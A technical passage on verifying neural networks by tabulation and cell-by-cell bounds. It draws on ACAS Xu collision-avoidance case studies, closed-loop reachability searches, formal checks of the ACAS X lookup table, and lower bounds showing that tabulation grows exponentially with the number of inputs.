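Most of these times include training, so they overstate how long the grid check takes. The number of state variables matters more. The method of Badings and colleagues fails in half of its runs with four state variables, and an ACAS Xu network has five inputs.

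## Can each cell be verified instead of each point?

The margin test runs the network at one point and allows for how much the output could change nearby. A program can instead calculate bounds on the output over a whole cell, which in this section means a box whose corners are grid points. The table then stores a proven range for each cell, or the set of decisions the network can make there, so answers from the table hold for the original network. Such a table takes much longer to build than a table of outputs.

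### Bounding one cell by hand

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. The small network from the previous section will do as an example:

u = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)
v = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = u + 2v

Take the cell in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

1. The sum 4x₁ − x₂ is smallest at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where it equals −1, and largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where it equals 4. After the ReLU, u therefore lies between 0 and 4.
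2. The sum x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so v lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output y therefore lies between 0 and 4 + 2·1 = 6.

The true range is 0 to 4. The computed range contains it but is too wide, because u reaches 4 only at one corner of the cell and v reaches 1 only at the opposite corner. The method adds the two maxima as if they could occur together.

Splitting the cell reduces the error:

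| Part of the cell | x₁ | x₂ | Computed range of y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
| Left half | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Right half | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Lower right quarter | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Upper right quarter | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

One split is enough to prove that y never exceeds 5. To prove that y never exceeds 4, we must also split the right half into quarters, and then cut the upper quarter at x₁ = 0.75, which brings its limit down to 4. The margin test could not prove this on any grid, because y equals 4 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so the margin there is zero. Interval bounds succeed because u is always active and v is always inactive in the lower right quarter, so the network is linear there and the computed range is exact.

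Better methods carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Over the whole cell, a straight line drawn above each ReLU gives

u ≤ 0.8·(4x₁ − x₂ + 1)
v ≤ 0.5·(x₂ − x₁ + 1).

Adding the first limit to twice the second gives y ≤ 2.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1.8, which is at most 4.2 in this cell. Opposing terms cancel before we look for the largest value, so this bound is much closer to the true maximum than 6, even without any splitting. DeepPoly, a bounding tool, uses linear bounds like these.

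### Reading the stored ranges

To check later whether y stays at or below a value c in a region P, a program reads every cell that overlaps P. If no cell's upper limit exceeds c, the property is true. If some cell's lower limit exceeds c, every input in that cell violates the property, so it is false. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because there may be a real violation in P, the computed range may be too wide, or the violation may lie in a part of the cell outside P.

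For a network with five scores, the ranges take ten numbers per cell, or 40 bytes, twice as much as a table of outputs needs per point. Separate ranges are also poor at showing which score is best. If one score is y and another is y + 1, their ranges over the cell above are 0 to 6 and 1 to 7, which overlap even though the second score is always higher. Bounding the difference between the scores gives exactly 1. For an advisory system, it is therefore often better to compare the scores during the analysis and store only the set of advisories that could have the best score in the cell, which takes five bits for five advisories. This set can be used to answer any query about which advisories can occur, but not queries about the scores.

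When the result is "unknown", the program can first run the network at a few points in both the cell and P. This takes the least compute, and one violating output is enough to answer the query. If none is found, the program can split the cell or pass it to an exact verifier. As with the margin test, however finely the cells are split, a decision boundary will still cross some of them. For those cells, the engineer can keep both advisories in the stored set and make later queries allow for either, or let a different system decide.

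### Splitting only where it helps

MathWorks' 2026 software example *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* shows how much the choice of cells matters. The program takes the advisory at the centre of each cell and tries to prove that the network gives the same one throughout the cell. When each input's range is divided into eight equal pieces, the proof fails for 82% of the cells. The adaptive version starts with one large cell and halves only the cells where the proof fails, down to a minimum width of 0.01 radians.

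The example fixes the distance at 15,000 feet, fixes both speeds, and lets the two angles take all values. The program proves a single advisory for 99.0% of this slice after checking 45,565 boxes. An even grid with 512 pieces per angle, about as fine as the smallest boxes, would need 262,144. A workshop version, MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Using Adaptive Mesh*, reaches the same percentage with 53,973 boxes. The unproven 1% contains the decision boundaries. The map also shows a small enclosed region where the network advises "strong right" between areas of "weak right" and "clear of conflict". MathWorks flags it as a place where the network may not be trustworthy. The proof covers only the two angles, so it doesn't apply to an intruder at any other distance, even 15,001 feet.

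Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, started from the lookup table instead. They grouped neighbouring table points that share an advisory into boxes as large as possible, then used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in each box. If not, they split the box until the pieces reached a minimum size, and recorded what share of its volume passed. Each network has more than 810,000 training points, so large boxes save many verifier runs. However, the boxes leave gaps between groups with different advisories, and these gaps contain the decision boundaries. Irfan and colleagues tried the method on about 1% of the boxes for 45 networks, and found that in some boxes the networks do not give the table's advisory everywhere.

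Training can also take the cells into account. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train certificates for control systems, the functions that must fall on average at every step. For each cell, they compute the worst violation that the interval bounds allow, then train the network to reduce the sum of these violations. When the sum reaches zero, training has proved that every condition holds in every cell. Conversely, they show that if a certificate satisfies the conditions strictly, the sum approaches zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds tighten with them. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the largest violations and occasionally merges neighbours again. Even so, the method is practical only up to about five state variables.

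### A network with a fallback table

Cell-by-cell proofs can also tell an aircraft when not to use its network. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues cut the input space into boxes along the grid lines of the official lookup table. For each box they ask whether

advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives in the box.

The table's advisories in a box are the ones at its corners. If the condition holds, the aircraft uses the network in that box. If the condition fails, or no tool can prove it, the aircraft uses the official table. The aircraft therefore has to carry the network, a list of the boxes where it uses the table, and the part of the table that covers them.

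The full five-input space evidently has 36.784 million boxes. The paper writes this as 36,784.10⁶, using the comma as a decimal point, as is standard in French, so it should not be read as almost 37 billion. With both speeds fixed there are 304,000 boxes, and 304,000 × 11 × 11 is exactly 36,784,000, which fits if the table has 12 values, and therefore 11 intervals, for each speed.

Damour and colleagues checked only the 304,000 boxes, all with the aircraft flying at 438 feet per second, the intruder at 414, and no time left before the loss of vertical separation. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, because the advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. Their argument is a judgement about the table, and the proofs do not cover other speeds.

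DeepPoly went first, because it is fast, but it can only answer "yes" or "unknown". The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then worked on the boxes it left open. To store a failed box, the aircraft needs its lower and upper corners. With three inputs and 4 bytes per number, that makes 24 bytes, so the reported sizes give the number of failed boxes:

| Network | DeepPoly | Exact solvers | Failed boxes, reported size | Failed boxes, number | Share of all boxes |
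|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, as verified with Reluplex in 2017 | 14 minutes | 63 hours | 974 kB | About 40,600 | 13% |
| Two new designs | 15 and 16 minutes | 48 and 56 hours | 4.1 and 4.0 kB | About 170 each | 0.06% |

The choice of network thus affected the fallback far more than the time the proofs took. The 24 bytes cover only the position of a box. Storing five scores for each of its eight corners, at 2 bytes per score, takes another 80 bytes. With the scores included, the fallback takes up to about 18 kB for a new design and 4.2 MB for the earlier one.

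These figures are in some doubt. Christensen and colleagues attribute fallbacks of 162 kB and 39 kB to the same paper, for networks with 50 units per layer and with decreasing layers. At 24 bytes per box, that would be about 6,750 and 1,625 failures, or 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes. They also give the networks' sizes as 122 and 218 MB, which is hard to reconcile with six hidden layers of 50 units, since one such network takes about 53 kB. According to the original paper, the failed boxes take roughly a tenth of the space of the networks, but 162 kB is less than a seven-hundredth of 122 MB. The smaller numbers in the table above seem more likely, but a designer should recount the failures before relying on them.

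DeepPoly took about 3 milliseconds per box, while running a network in Jia and Rinard's batches took about a microsecond per grid point. DeepPoly worked best where the advisories' scores are far apart. Most boxes that needed the exact solvers are where ACAS Xu orders a turn, which is where a mistake would matter most. If the full space took the same time per box, DeepPoly would need about 30 hours and the exact solvers between 240 and 320 days. Boxes that also span a range of speeds would probably take longer, though many computers could share the work.

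The condition is also slightly weaker than it looks. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, and the network has to give that advisory throughout the box. In the remaining boxes, the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere. This is sensible, because the network's decision boundary may cross the box in a different place from the table's. But if the table gives "strong left" at a single grid point and "weak left" at all its neighbours, every box around that point allows both, so a network that never gives "strong left" there still passes. Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, but this condition does not guarantee that even at the grid points.

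Later fallback tables from the German Aerospace Center cover individual points rather than whole cells. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) proposed storing only the points where a network is known to fail. The 2026 version guarantees agreement with the lookup table only at the grid points, and Christensen and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to intervals for future work.

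Their complete systems take 4.76 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 222.83 MiB for VerticalCAS. The correction table takes up nearly all of the VerticalCAS total, partly because its search structure uses about 280 bytes per stored point. They estimate that a compact format using 17 bytes per point would shrink the whole VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. The current version takes less than 50 microseconds per query on a desktop processor, which is fast enough for ACAS X, which needs one advisory per second.

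Either kind of fallback appeals to regulators because the official table already serves as the specification. An applicant can show that the network agrees with the table wherever the network is in use, and use the table everywhere else. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) sets out such an argument for ACAS Xu, based on an industry standard that was still being drafted.

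### Seventy-four million cells

Julian and Kochenderfer needed to know what their networks could advise in every possible situation, so that they could follow whole encounters. They divided the inputs into cells and asked the verifier ReluVal, for each network and each advisory, whether the network could give that advisory anywhere in the cell:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 74.1 million | 653,600 |
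| Networks × advisories | 40 × 5 = 200 | 9 × 9 = 81 |
| Verifier queries | 14.8 billion | 52.5 million |
| Processor time | 227 hours | 5.54 hours |
| Average time per query | 55 microseconds | 380 microseconds |

The 227 hours cover only the networks, not the movement of the aircraft. Each query was quick because the cells are small and each network has only three inputs and 125 hidden units. The queries are independent, so 64 processor cores would finish the horizontal system in under four hours.

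The cells are much finer than the lookup table's grid, which has 53,792 points per network, because the analysis assumes that any advisory in a cell's set could occur anywhere in that cell. In a large cell crossed by a decision boundary, the analysis would treat both left and right turns as possible at every point, although the network would choose only one. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used heading cells one degree wide and made the position cells smallest near a collision and on the paths that lead there. The answers take about 1.9 gigabytes at one bit per query, compared with 43 megabytes for the five scores at every grid point of the 40 networks.

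Sensor errors made the problem much harder. To account for an error in the intruder's position of up to 5% of its distance, they enlarged every cell by that amount before running ReluVal. The queries took about a hundred times as long, which would be more than 20,000 processor hours. Many of the enlarged cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right".

Such a table is most useful when it is reused. The stored sets depend on the network but not on how fast the pilot reacts or how sharply the aircraft turns, so the same sets can serve for many assumptions about the flight. Julian and Kochenderfer, for instance, tried seven limits on the pilot's vertical acceleration without querying the networks again. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* later approached the same flight problem by working backwards from collisions.

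## Does a verified table make the whole system safe?

A verified table does not by itself make the whole system safe. A rule such as property 9 covers one output of the network, while an encounter between two aircraft can last more than two minutes, with a new advisory every second. Each advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the next input, and it also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. To show that the aircraft stay apart, an engineer has to analyse the closed loop, which is the network together with the moving aircraft.

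Bak and Tran's paper *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* describes an encounter where the system causes a collision. The aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. If neither turned, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for the next 54 seconds. These turns bring the aircraft back into the intruder's path, until the two are 254 feet apart. Each advisory turns the aircraft by 1.5 or 3 degrees, and it takes the whole sequence to produce the collision.

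### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work backwards to the situations that could have led to them. In a simpler example, a vehicle drives towards a wall at 12 metres per second. Once a second, a network receives the distance to the wall and either lets the vehicle continue or stops it instantly. Coming within 10 metres of the wall counts as a crash. The network stops the vehicle at any distance below 21.5 metres, which is slightly too late, because a vehicle at 21.75 metres continues and is 9.75 metres from the wall a second later.

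Suppose the system now rounds the distance to the middle of a 10-metre-wide cell before passing it to the network. A vehicle that has just crashed was between 12 and 22 metres away one second earlier. Distances from 12 to 20 metres round to 15, where the network stops the vehicle, so no crash can come from there. Distances from 20 to 22 metres round to 25, where the network lets the vehicle continue. A vehicle in that range was 32 to 34 metres away one second before, 44 to 46 metres away a second before that, and, several seconds further back, 104 to 106 metres away. The system with rounding can therefore crash if vehicles start more than 100 metres away.

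For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran round the relative position, the aircraft's own heading and both speeds, and then calculate the network's usual inputs from the rounded values. The straight sides of the square position cells make it possible to calculate exactly which cells a set of states touches, whereas cells based on distance and angle would have curved sides. The search has five steps:

1. **Divide the collisions into pieces.** A collision here means a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation left. Each piece covers a small range of positions, headings and speeds, together with the last advisory. It also records whether the aircraft flew at the same altitude throughout or gradually lost vertical separation.
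2. **Go back one second.** For a known advisory, a matrix multiplication gives the exact set of earlier states.
3. **Run the networks.** The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so the program tries all five. It runs each network at the grid points of the cells that the earlier set touches, and discards the cells where the network gives a different advisory from the one in step 2.
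4. **Look for a starting state.** Encounters start more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond that distance, the rounded system can reach a collision.
5. **Repeat.** Otherwise the program returns to step 2 with the states that remain. If none remain, the system cannot reach that piece.

If the search clears every piece, the rounded system is safe under the assumptions about flight. Suppose instead that it had a path to a collision. The last state on the path lies in one of the pieces, and the state before it lies in the set from step 2. The rounded system gave the required advisory there, so step 3 would have kept that state. The same reasoning applies to every earlier state, so the search would have followed the path back to its start, which step 4 would have reported.

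This search doesn't need a complete table, because it runs the networks only at the points it reaches as it works backward from a collision. With squares 500 feet wide, speeds 100 feet per second apart and headings 1.5 degrees apart, a complete table would have about 1.5 billion points for each of the 45 networks.

### What the search found

At that spacing, the collisions form 1,267,200 pieces: 4 squares, 11 ranges of own speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 advisories and 2 vertical situations. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting states without rounding, the original system collided too. They then tried narrower ranges of speed:

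| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Position and speed spacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 500 ft, 100 ft/s | Collisions in the rounded and original systems |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 250 ft, 50 ft/s | Rounded system safe; 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Refined until a replay collided | Collision in the original system at an own speed of 964.1 |
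| 200 | 185 | 250 ft, fixed speeds | Rounded system safe; 38,400 pieces in 60.6 seconds |

Some of the collisions might be preventable. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft, flying at only 140 feet per second, was too slow to get out of the way in time. A longer range might help, though the networks would need retraining. In the collision at 964.1 feet per second, the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit. The paper suggests that they could have avoided this collision by ending the right turn a few seconds earlier.

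The last row uses the same speeds as the HorizontalCAS analysis that took 227 processor-hours. The computation in that row took 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which can amount to about 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundred times less, even though the networks were larger. But the HorizontalCAS analysis applies to networks without rounding and can allow for slow pilots and inaccurate sensors.

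All four results in the table assume ideal flight:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft keeps a constant speed and changes only its heading.
- It follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict".
- The sensors make no errors.
- Collisions count only if they occur at one of the moments, a second apart, when the system gives an advisory.

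These assumptions make the collisions more worrying, since the system fails even when the sensors, pilot and intruder cause no difficulties. They also weaken the safety proofs, because a real intruder may turn and a real pilot may hesitate. Checking for collisions once a second matters most at high speed, because two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole collision zone in half a second and so could collide between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis by enlarging the sets of states to cover the time between checks.

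### What refinement guarantees

When the search finds a path to a collision in the rounded system, the program picks a starting state from the middle of the set it found and replays it in the original system. If the replay doesn't collide, the program halves one of the spacings and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this repetition always ends, either when the search proves the rounded system safe or when a replay produces a collision in the original system.

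The first outcome doesn't show that the original system is safe. The vehicle and the wall provide a counterexample:

| Cell width | What the search finds | Replay in the original system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | A crash path starting between 104 and 106 m | From 105 m, the vehicle reaches 21 m and stops |
| 5 m | The same path, because 20 to 25 m rounds to 22.5 m | The same |
| 2.5 m | No path, because 20 to 22.5 m rounds to 21.25 m, where the network stops the vehicle | None needed |

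The process ends in the third row with a correct proof that the rounded system is safe. But in the original system, a vehicle that starts at 105.75 metres reaches 21.75 metres, continues and crashes. Halving the cells once more would reveal this. The range from 21.25 to 22.5 metres would then round to 21.875, where the network lets the vehicle continue, and the replay would pass through 21.625 metres and crash. A safety proof at one spacing therefore doesn't guarantee safety at a finer one either.

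The theorem also doesn't limit how long the process takes. If a small ball of starting states all receive the same advisories and all collide, a fine enough grid contains a piece whose paths start inside that ball, so the replay ends in a collision. If only isolated starting states collide, the proof relies on computers representing only finitely many numbers, and the grid may have to become as fine as the spacing between those numbers.

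The proof for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second thus applies only to an aircraft that rounds its state the way Bak and Tran describe. It doesn't cover Jia and Rinard's system, which rounds distances and angles instead.

Rounding the inputs to a network that has already been trained can make it perform worse. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) avoids this by rounding inputs during training. An extra layer replaces each input with an interval, so the network learns one output for all the values in that interval. A program can then follow the closed loop by querying the network once per combination of intervals, without using its weights. In the paper's experiments, these networks performed about as well as ordinary ones.

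### Why random simulation misses these collisions

Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters in level flight and another 150 million with changing altitude. They ran them in batches of 1.5 million, as in the original tests, and drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range:

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
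| Highest own speed in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Highest own speed in a collision found by working backwards (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

With changing altitude, the rate is about seven collisions in 150 million simulations. A batch of 1.5 million would have about a 93% chance of containing none. A collision requires the countdown to the loss of vertical separation to match the time when the aircraft meet, which rarely happens at random.

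Simulation mostly found the easiest kind of collision, between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In the level-flight collisions, the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, though the paper's text reverses which was slow and which was fast. The slowest intruder in these collisions flew at 927.6 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with one flying at 390.1.

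These rates are not estimates of the risk in real traffic, where some speeds and angles are much more common than others. The usual measure of that risk compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many realistic encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter where the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path.

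Working backwards can also save computing time when the network is slow to run. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) studies an aircraft controller that receives camera images. The method creates an image for each point on a grid of aircraft positions, stores the network's responses, and uses dynamic programming to find the states that lead to failure. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a path from every grid point. However, the figures given for that estimate, 100,000 simulations of 6 seconds each, add up to only about 7 days, which would still make the method about 25 times faster.

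### Checking the ACAS X table itself

Another way to deal with the closed loop is to prove facts about flight first, then check the table against them. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) does this for the version of ACAS X designed for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, the paper defines a safe region, a set of situations in which a pilot who follows the advisory can't collide with an intruder that flies straight. It uses a theorem prover to confirm that the aircraft never collide if the system gives each advisory only in that advisory's safe region.

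For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level, the intruder is 5,500 feet ahead, and the two are closing at 500 feet per second. The system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the pilot's aircraft has climbed at least 211 feet by then. A collision requires a vertical distance of 100 feet or less, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts less than 111 feet above the aircraft. One formula covers all such cases, so testing a table entry takes a little arithmetic instead of a search through every possible future.

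Jeannin and colleagues tested all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. At these points, the table's advisory is outside its safe region although another advisory would be safe. The other 97.7% include points where no available advisory meets the safety condition, so they are not all safe.

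In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead, 600 feet higher and descending, and will draw level with it horizontally in 20 seconds. If the aircraft kept climbing, it would pass about 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", so the aircraft levels off after rising about 70 feet, and the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of its altitude. The developers had independently found this behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it.

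Many counterexamples don't lead to collisions, because the system can change its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) therefore also accepts an advisory if a later one could still prevent the collision. This reduces the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots react and how strongly they accelerate. The calculations took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

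The 2016 paper calls the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because the real system interpolates between grid points. Using the nearest grid point instead would not close this gap on its own. Rounding changes the input to the table but not the position of the aircraft, so an advisory that is safe at the grid point may be unsafe elsewhere in its cell. A proof would have to show that the whole cell lies in the safe region of its advisory.

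Faults in a table also carry over to any system that copies it. The corrected networks of Christensen and colleagues match the lookup table at every grid point, so if the table's advisory there leads to a collision, the networks' advisory does too. Jeannin and colleagues suggest checking each advisory against its safe region during flight and replacing it if it fails the check.

### Closed-loop proofs without rounding

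Several methods analyse the original network by calculating sets of states that are slightly too large. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backwards, as Bak and Tran do, but encloses all the states that could have led to a collision instead of calculating them exactly. If the enclosing sets contain no starting state, the original system is safe. For a drone with six state variables, proving safety with an even division required at least five parts per variable, or 15,625 pieces in total.

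*Closing the Loop* (2026) works forwards from the starting states. For each step, it calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in. The system passes if none of these sets touches a forbidden region and at least one lies entirely inside the goal. This proof covers only a fixed number of steps. The test systems range from one with two state variables to a simplified aeroplane with twelve.

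The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues remove the time limit. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) used them in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* to check the original VerticalCAS networks. They extended a verifier to handle the regions' curved boundaries and tested whether a network could ever give an advisory outside its safe region. The check covers every input in the range they tested, including those between grid points. They object that Bak and Tran, by rounding, analyse only a substitute for the real system.

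Teuber and colleagues tested eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", against intruders in level flight. Two passed, in about 17 and 21 minutes. The other six failed, with the first violation found after 2 to 83 minutes. In one case, a network that had previously advised a climb switched to a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The check ignores the networks' "clear of conflict" advisories. When they tried climbing or descending intruders, they also found violations in the two networks that had passed.

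## Why does tabulation fail for inputs with many dimensions?

A grid with k values for each of d inputs has kᵈ points, so every additional input multiplies the size of the table by k. Five inputs are manageable, but ten usually aren't. In the earlier examples with L = 10, a spacing of 0.02 kept the error within 0.1. Covering the range from 0 to 1 at that spacing takes 50 values per input, one at the centre of each cell. The table below assumes a million runs a second, about the speed that Jia and Rinard measured for their large network, and 20 bytes per point:

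| Inputs | Grid points | Time to run the network on all of them | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds | 50 kilobytes |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 5 minutes | 6.25 gigabytes |
| 10 | About 10¹⁷ | 3,100 years | 2 million terabytes |

Tabulation is still too slow with a slightly coarser grid. With 41 values per input, as many as Jia and Rinard use for each angle, tabulating ten inputs would take about 425 years at a million evaluations per second. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only one more input in the same time. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 32 for five inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

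Images have far too many inputs to tabulate. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels, the usual format for handwritten digits in machine-learning tests, has 784 inputs. With 256 grey levels per pixel there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures, and with only black and white there are still about 10²³⁶. Adding dimensions also increases how far a point can be from the nearest grid point. With 784 inputs, this maximum Euclidean distance, called the covering radius, is 14 times the grid spacing.

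### No choice of points avoids the problem

In the worst case, a method that can only run the network and look at the output can't use far fewer inputs than a regular grid, however cleverly it chooses them.

Suppose the input to f is d numbers between 0 and 1, and f is known to have Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm. A method may run f at n points, where the choice of each point can depend on the earlier outputs. It must then give the value of f at every point in the domain to within ε.

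1. Let every run return zero.
2. Draw a cube with sides of length 2ε/L around each of the n inputs. Together the cubes have a volume of at most n·(2ε/L)ᵈ.
3. If that volume is less than 1, some input x* lies outside all the cubes, more than ε/L away from every input that the method tried.
4. Let g(x) be L times the distance from x to the nearest input tried. This function has Lipschitz constant L and is zero at all n inputs, but it exceeds ε at x*. Its negative, −g, is also zero at all n inputs and lies below −ε at x*.
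5. As with the earlier table of zeros, any single answer at x* is wrong by more than ε for either g or −g.

The method therefore needs at least (L/2ε)ᵈ runs. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 50ᵈ, the number of points in the grid above, so no other choice of points would need fewer runs. Choosing each point after seeing the earlier outputs doesn't help either, because every output is zero and so can't guide the next choice.

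The same argument gives a lower bound on the number of runs needed to prove a property. If every computed output satisfies the property with a margin of exactly m, fewer than (L/2m)ᵈ runs can't rule out a function that matches those outputs but violates the property at another input. A regular grid needs only slightly more points than this to meet the margin condition, so better placement can't reduce the number much in the worst case.

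Results of this kind go back at least to 1971, when Sukharev's *Optimal strategies of the search for an extremum* studied how to find a function's largest or smallest value. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) suggests that Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin, also in 1971, may have been the first to publish a bound with explicit constants for any number of inputs. Mathematicians call the exponential growth the curse of dimensionality, a term Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. Novak and Woźniakowski's 2008 book on which problems avoid this curse uses the integration of Lipschitz functions as the first of its twelve examples.

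The average of a Lipschitz function is almost as expensive to guarantee as its individual values. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) gives Sukharev's exact result, in which the best method again runs the function at the centres of a regular grid. With m values per input, the guaranteed error is

L·d / ((2d + 2)·m).

For ten inputs, L = 10 and an error of 0.1, m has to be 46 instead of 50.

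### Does it help to know more about the function?

The function g in step 4 has a separate dip to zero at every point tried, so a network that computes it may have to be enormous. Knowing that f is a small network might therefore reduce the number of runs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved that the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their result covers ReLU networks of a fixed depth, with layers of up to 3d units and a limit on the size of the weights, and it holds even for methods that choose points adaptively or at random. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, reaching an accuracy of 1/1024 at every point takes at least 10¹⁶⁰ runs. A grid of that size would have about 47 billion values per input, so much of the total comes from how steep a seven-layer network can be.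 A network known to be less steep would need fewer runs, but the number would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Tabulation can fail even for very smooth functions. *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) considers functions whose derivatives of every order never exceed 1 in absolute value. For ten inputs, its argument pairs up the inputs to form five sums, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on. Multiplying these sums together in every combination gives 32 terms, counting the constant, and each term can have any coefficient. Requiring an output of zero on each of 31 runs gives 31 linear equations in 32 coefficients, so some nonzero function satisfies them all. Scaled to a largest absolute value of 1, this function also meets the limits on the derivatives, so the 31 runs cannot distinguish it from the zero function.

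In general, for an even number of inputs d, achieving any error below 1 takes at least 2^(d/2) runs. That is only 32 runs for ten inputs, but about 10¹¹⁸ for 784. Replacing the ReLU with a smoother unit would therefore not be enough to make tabulation tractable for images.

A limit on the slope helps only if it is very strict. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) shows that, when estimating a function's average, the curse disappears only if the function's Euclidean Lipschitz constant shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. The diagonal of the input cube has length √d, so such a function becomes almost constant over the whole cube.

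These are worst-case results, and a particular function can be much easier. The adaptive grids described earlier save runs when most cells pass at a coarse spacing. Perevozchikov (1990), in *The complexity of the computation of the global extremum*, found a similar saving in the search for a function's minimum. Finding the minimum of a general Lipschitz function of n inputs to within ε takes on the order of ε⁻ⁿ runs, but a method that discards unpromising regions needs fewer if the set of near-minimal inputs shrinks quickly enough as ε falls. Outputs at finitely many points can't establish whether the function has this property. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) states more generally that only stronger assumptions about the function avoid the curse of dimensionality, whatever the approximation method.

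### Reading the weights

The lower bound doesn't apply to methods that read the network's weights. Its proof replaces one function with another that has the same outputs at every input tried. This replacement is impossible when a method has access to the weights, because the weights determine the function.

Suppose a network computes a single weighted sum of 784 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Its largest output is the sum of its positive weights plus any constant term, which takes 784 steps to find. A table of only the corners of the input space would have about 10²³⁶ entries. Exact verification of networks with ReLU units is NP-complete, so the work can again grow exponentially, but the amount depends on the particular network and not just on the number of inputs.

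### A transformer whose inputs have no gaps

Some networks accept only finitely many inputs, so a complete table can prove any property of their outputs without rounding or a Lipschitz constant. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such networks to compare exhaustive checking with proofs based on the weights. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 0.9992 over 151 trained models.

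The paper estimates that that check takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or eight million per sequence. An efficient program would probably need only about 2⁴⁰ in total, because the matrix products in one run of such a small model take about 70,000 operations.

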